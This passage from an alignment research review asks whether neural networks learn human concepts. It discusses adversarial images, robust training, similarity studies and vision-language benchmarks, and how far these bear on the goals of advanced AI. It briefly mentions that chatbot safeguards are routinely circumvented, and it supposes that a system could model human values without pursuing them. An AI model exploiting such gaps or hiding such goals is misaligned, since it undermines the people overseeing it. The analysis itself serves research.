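*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes more favourable evidence from Du and colleagues, who analysed 4.7 million judgements about which of three objects is the odd one out. The judgements came from people, the language model ChatGPT-3.5, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also takes images. The researchers summarised each group's judgements with 66 dimensions, such as "animal-related", and the models' dimensions resembled people's. But both models had learned from large amounts of human writing,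 so they may have copied human concepts rather than arrived at them independently. Copying would still suit someone who wants a system with human concepts, but the resemblance is weak evidence that other kinds of mind would develop the same ones.

### Can training remove the mismatch?

In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who both write on alignment, disagreed about this. Zack Davis quotes the exchange in his 2024 essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles*. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to leave "weird squiggles" in whatever a network learns, meaning inputs that look ordinary by the standards of the training data but get a label nobody intended. He predicted that by the time anyone was trying to build general AI with machine learning, competitive training methods would still leave squiggles that a powerful intelligence could find. He also thought no realistic amount of extra computing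 power would remove them.

Christiano's best guess was that correctly classifying every perturbed photograph takes a larger network, and therefore more data, than correctly classifying most of them. He thought adversarial training would probably work with enough capacity and data.

Davis sees later results as a clue that the squiggles can be removed, though he calls his own eyes "inexpert". One of his examples is a robust network that Mądry and colleagues trained on handwritten digits. Attacks did little damage until the ℓ2 change reached about 4, and by then they altered the digits in ways people could understand. For instance, they erased part of the loop of a 9 to make a 7 or a 4, although some meaningless specks remained. He finds the photographs that Gaziv and colleagues altered even more striking, because their attacks on a robust network also changed people's answers.

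Yudkowsky's prediction has so far held for image classifiers. Companies are now trying to build general AI, and Reznik and colleagues needed only a simple evolutionary search to find pictures that leading robust networks label differently from people. Christiano's claim is harder to test because he didn't say how much capacity and data would be enough. Larger robust networks did no better in Reznik and colleagues' study, but they had all learned from similar photographs, so the study tested capacity without varying the data much.

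Some evidence suggests that size helps. *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that larger language models tend to be harder to attack, and that attackers need more computation for each gain in success. Size alone was a limited defence, though, and adversarial training gave a better trend. In the comments on Davis's essay, readers discussed a vision transformer with about 22 billion weights that relied on shape rather than texture 87% of the time, compared with 96% for people. One reader suspected that its designers had aimed for this result, in which case size may not fully explain it.

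### What adversarial training takes for granted

Another comment on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* argues that adversarial training would be hard to apply to a system that searches for good outcomes. The method needs a known set of attacks, and it assumes that none of them changes the right label.

A system acting in the world might bring about almost any situation, so it is unclear which attacks to train it against. Its designers also cannot assume that a small change makes no difference, since moving one decimal point in a prescription can turn a safe dose into a lethal one. They could ask people to judge each new situation, but this would be slow and expensive, and human judgement may also be vulnerable to adversarial examples.

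Another commenter suspects that many useful categories, such as profitable business plans, have boundaries too intricate for any classifier to be robust near them. Davis answers that an intricate boundary can still be learnable. He worries that a classifier could be accurate on every normal business plan and still fail on one that someone constructs to exploit it.

Fort, whose multi-resolution classifier was described earlier, considers adversarial images a small version of the alignment problem. People can recognise a tortoise or a good action without being able to write down how they do it, so they try to teach machines both abilities through examples. In ordinary tests, a machine then seems to have learned the ability, because its failures are too rare to meet by chance, though they can still be extremely numerous. If only one in 10^100 of the roughly 10^362,507 possible 224 by 224 colour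 images fooled a network, nobody would find one by accident, but about 10^362,407 of them would exist for an attacker to find.

Fort therefore regards adversarial training as patching failures one by one, like the safety measures on chatbots, which users routinely get around. This understates the effect of the training, because robust networks also resist attacks on images that were not used in training. But they still make many mistakes under attack.

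He recommends vision as a proving ground because it is the easier problem and has established tests. Even this problem is difficult, as a stronger attack on his own classifier cut its robust accuracy to a fraction of the original estimate. The analogy is limited because researchers can usually spot a failure in vision at a glance, while the consequences of an action may take years to appear. But designers can make a system check with people before it does anything unusual, which an image classifier cannot do.

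### Similarity judgements on ordinary photographs

Studies with ordinary photographs cover far more concepts than the synthesised images do. In the odd-one-out task, people see three pictures and choose the one that differs most from the other two. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, compared networks with 1.46 million such choices, made by 5,301 people about 1,854 kinds of object. To obtain a network's choice, they treated its activity for each picture as a list of numbers and computed the cosine similarity of each pair:

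cos(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The network's odd one out is the picture outside the most similar pair. If the similarity is 0.5 for a fox and a starfish, 0.4 for the fox and a cat, and 0.3 for the cat and the starfish, the odd one out is the cat. Guessing would match people's choices a third of the time, and the noise ceiling is about 67%.

A network's agreement with people had almost no relation to its ImageNet accuracy (correlation 0.099). Size and architecture made essentially no difference either, while training data and objective mattered much more. The networks represented food and animals well but did poorly on concepts related to sport or royalty. Fitting a linear transformation, which reweights and mixes the values in a network's activity, substantially improved agreement on new pictures and on two other sets of human judgements. Much of the information behind people's choices was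 therefore already in the networks, but weighted wrongly.

*Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025), published by Google DeepMind in November 2025, describes a way to correct which features vision models emphasise. In one example, most people pick the starfish as the odd one out from a fox, a starfish and a cat, but most vision models pick the cat because they rely on superficial features such as background colour and texture. The set of human judgements is large but covers only a few thousand images, so a powerful model trained directly on it soon overfits and forgets earlier skills. The researchers avoided this in three steps.

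1. They kept a pretrained vision model fixed and trained a small adapter on top of it to predict people's choices.
2. They used this "teacher" to produce millions of odd-one-out choices for a million other images.
3. They trained other models, the "students", on the teacher's choices.

The student models agreed with people substantially more often, including on a new set of judgements. They tended to be uncertain about the choices that took people longest. They were also better at learning a category from a single image and more reliable when the type of image changed.

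These results show that training can bring a model's similarity judgements closer to people's without making it worse at other tasks. But the students learned mostly from the teacher, so they may have copied its mistakes about people's judgements. Lampinen and Greff don't describe searching for images that exploit such mistakes. A researcher could do so by synthesising metamers from a student and from the same model before the extra training, then checking whether people recognise the student's metamers more often.

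### Vision-language models in 2026

No published study appears to have optimised images against a current vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, and then systematically measured what people see in them. Wybitul and colleagues came closest in 2026 with images made using Gemma 3, but another AI model judged most of the results. Outside researchers cannot compute gradients for companies' strongest models because the weights are private, but they could run the experiment on models with public weights.

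Other studies from 2026 show how such models handle difficult images that were not optimised to fool them. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) analysed errors on distorted photographs. They graded each distortion by how much it lowered people's accuracy, so that they could compare distortions of similar difficulty. Vision-language models made the most consistently human-like errors, but no model's errors matched people's nearly as closely as people's errors matched each other's.

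The remaining studies measure something less directly related to shared concepts.

- *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) tested eight models on pictures that contradict common sense. Three small open models scored 35% to 37%, compared with about 80% on normal pictures, and the accuracy of proprietary models fell by about 30 percentage points.
- *Seeing Is Believing?* (2026) used visual illusions and anomalies. Gemini 3 Pro did best with an average of 69%, against 29% for random choice. GPT-4 Turbo scored 40% without seeing the pictures, so the wording of the questions gave some answers away.
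- *Aligned Machine* (2026) compared people's similarity judgements with those of embedding models, which turn text or images into lists of numbers. Text-only models agreed with people 57% to 69% of the time, and models that also take images 52% to 57%.

A model that fails on a strange picture may have the human concept but misread the picture, or answer based on what is usual instead of what the picture shows. Low scores on these tests therefore don't show that a model draws its categories differently from people. High scores wouldn't show that it draws them the same way, because none of these tests involves searching for the images a particular model is most likely to get wrong.

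### From image labels to goals

The argument from images to the behaviour of advanced AI takes several steps, and the experiments address only some of them.

| Step | Evidence from the experiments |
|---|---|
| A network that labels photographs correctly has the human concept. | Metamers and controversial stimuli show that this often fails. |
| Images that score very highly for a concept still look right to people. | This is often true for robust networks and seldom for ordinary ones without an image prior. |
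| What holds for "cat" also holds for "fair" or "harmful". | There is almost none, because the optimised images show visible things. |
| What holds for a classifier also holds for a system that plans and acts. | There is none, because the networks only label or compare images. |
| A system that has a human concept will pursue it. | There is none, because the networks have no goals. |

Going from concepts like "cat" to concepts like "fair" is difficult partly because people can identify a cat by looking at it. A river may look clean in a picture but be polluted upstream, and people who know all the facts may still disagree about whether an outcome is fair. In the odd-one-out tests, the same networks did well on animals and poorly on royalty, which suggests that success with one kind of concept doesn't guarantee success with another.

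A system could represent human values accurately without pursuing them, and use them only to predict what people will do. Davis similarly calls having the right concept necessary but perhaps not sufficient for doing the right thing. Even if a system agreed with people on every image, that would not show that it had good goals. Disagreement is more informative, because a system can't reliably aim at something it represents wrongly.

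The harm a wrong concept does also depends on how the system uses it. In the earlier photograph example, a score with some error still picked out a very catlike picture as long as the search was limited to real photographs. A system that chooses between a few familiar plans, and that people can correct, is in a similar position. The argument from extreme examples applies fully only to a system that searches far beyond familiar cases and acts on whatever it finds.
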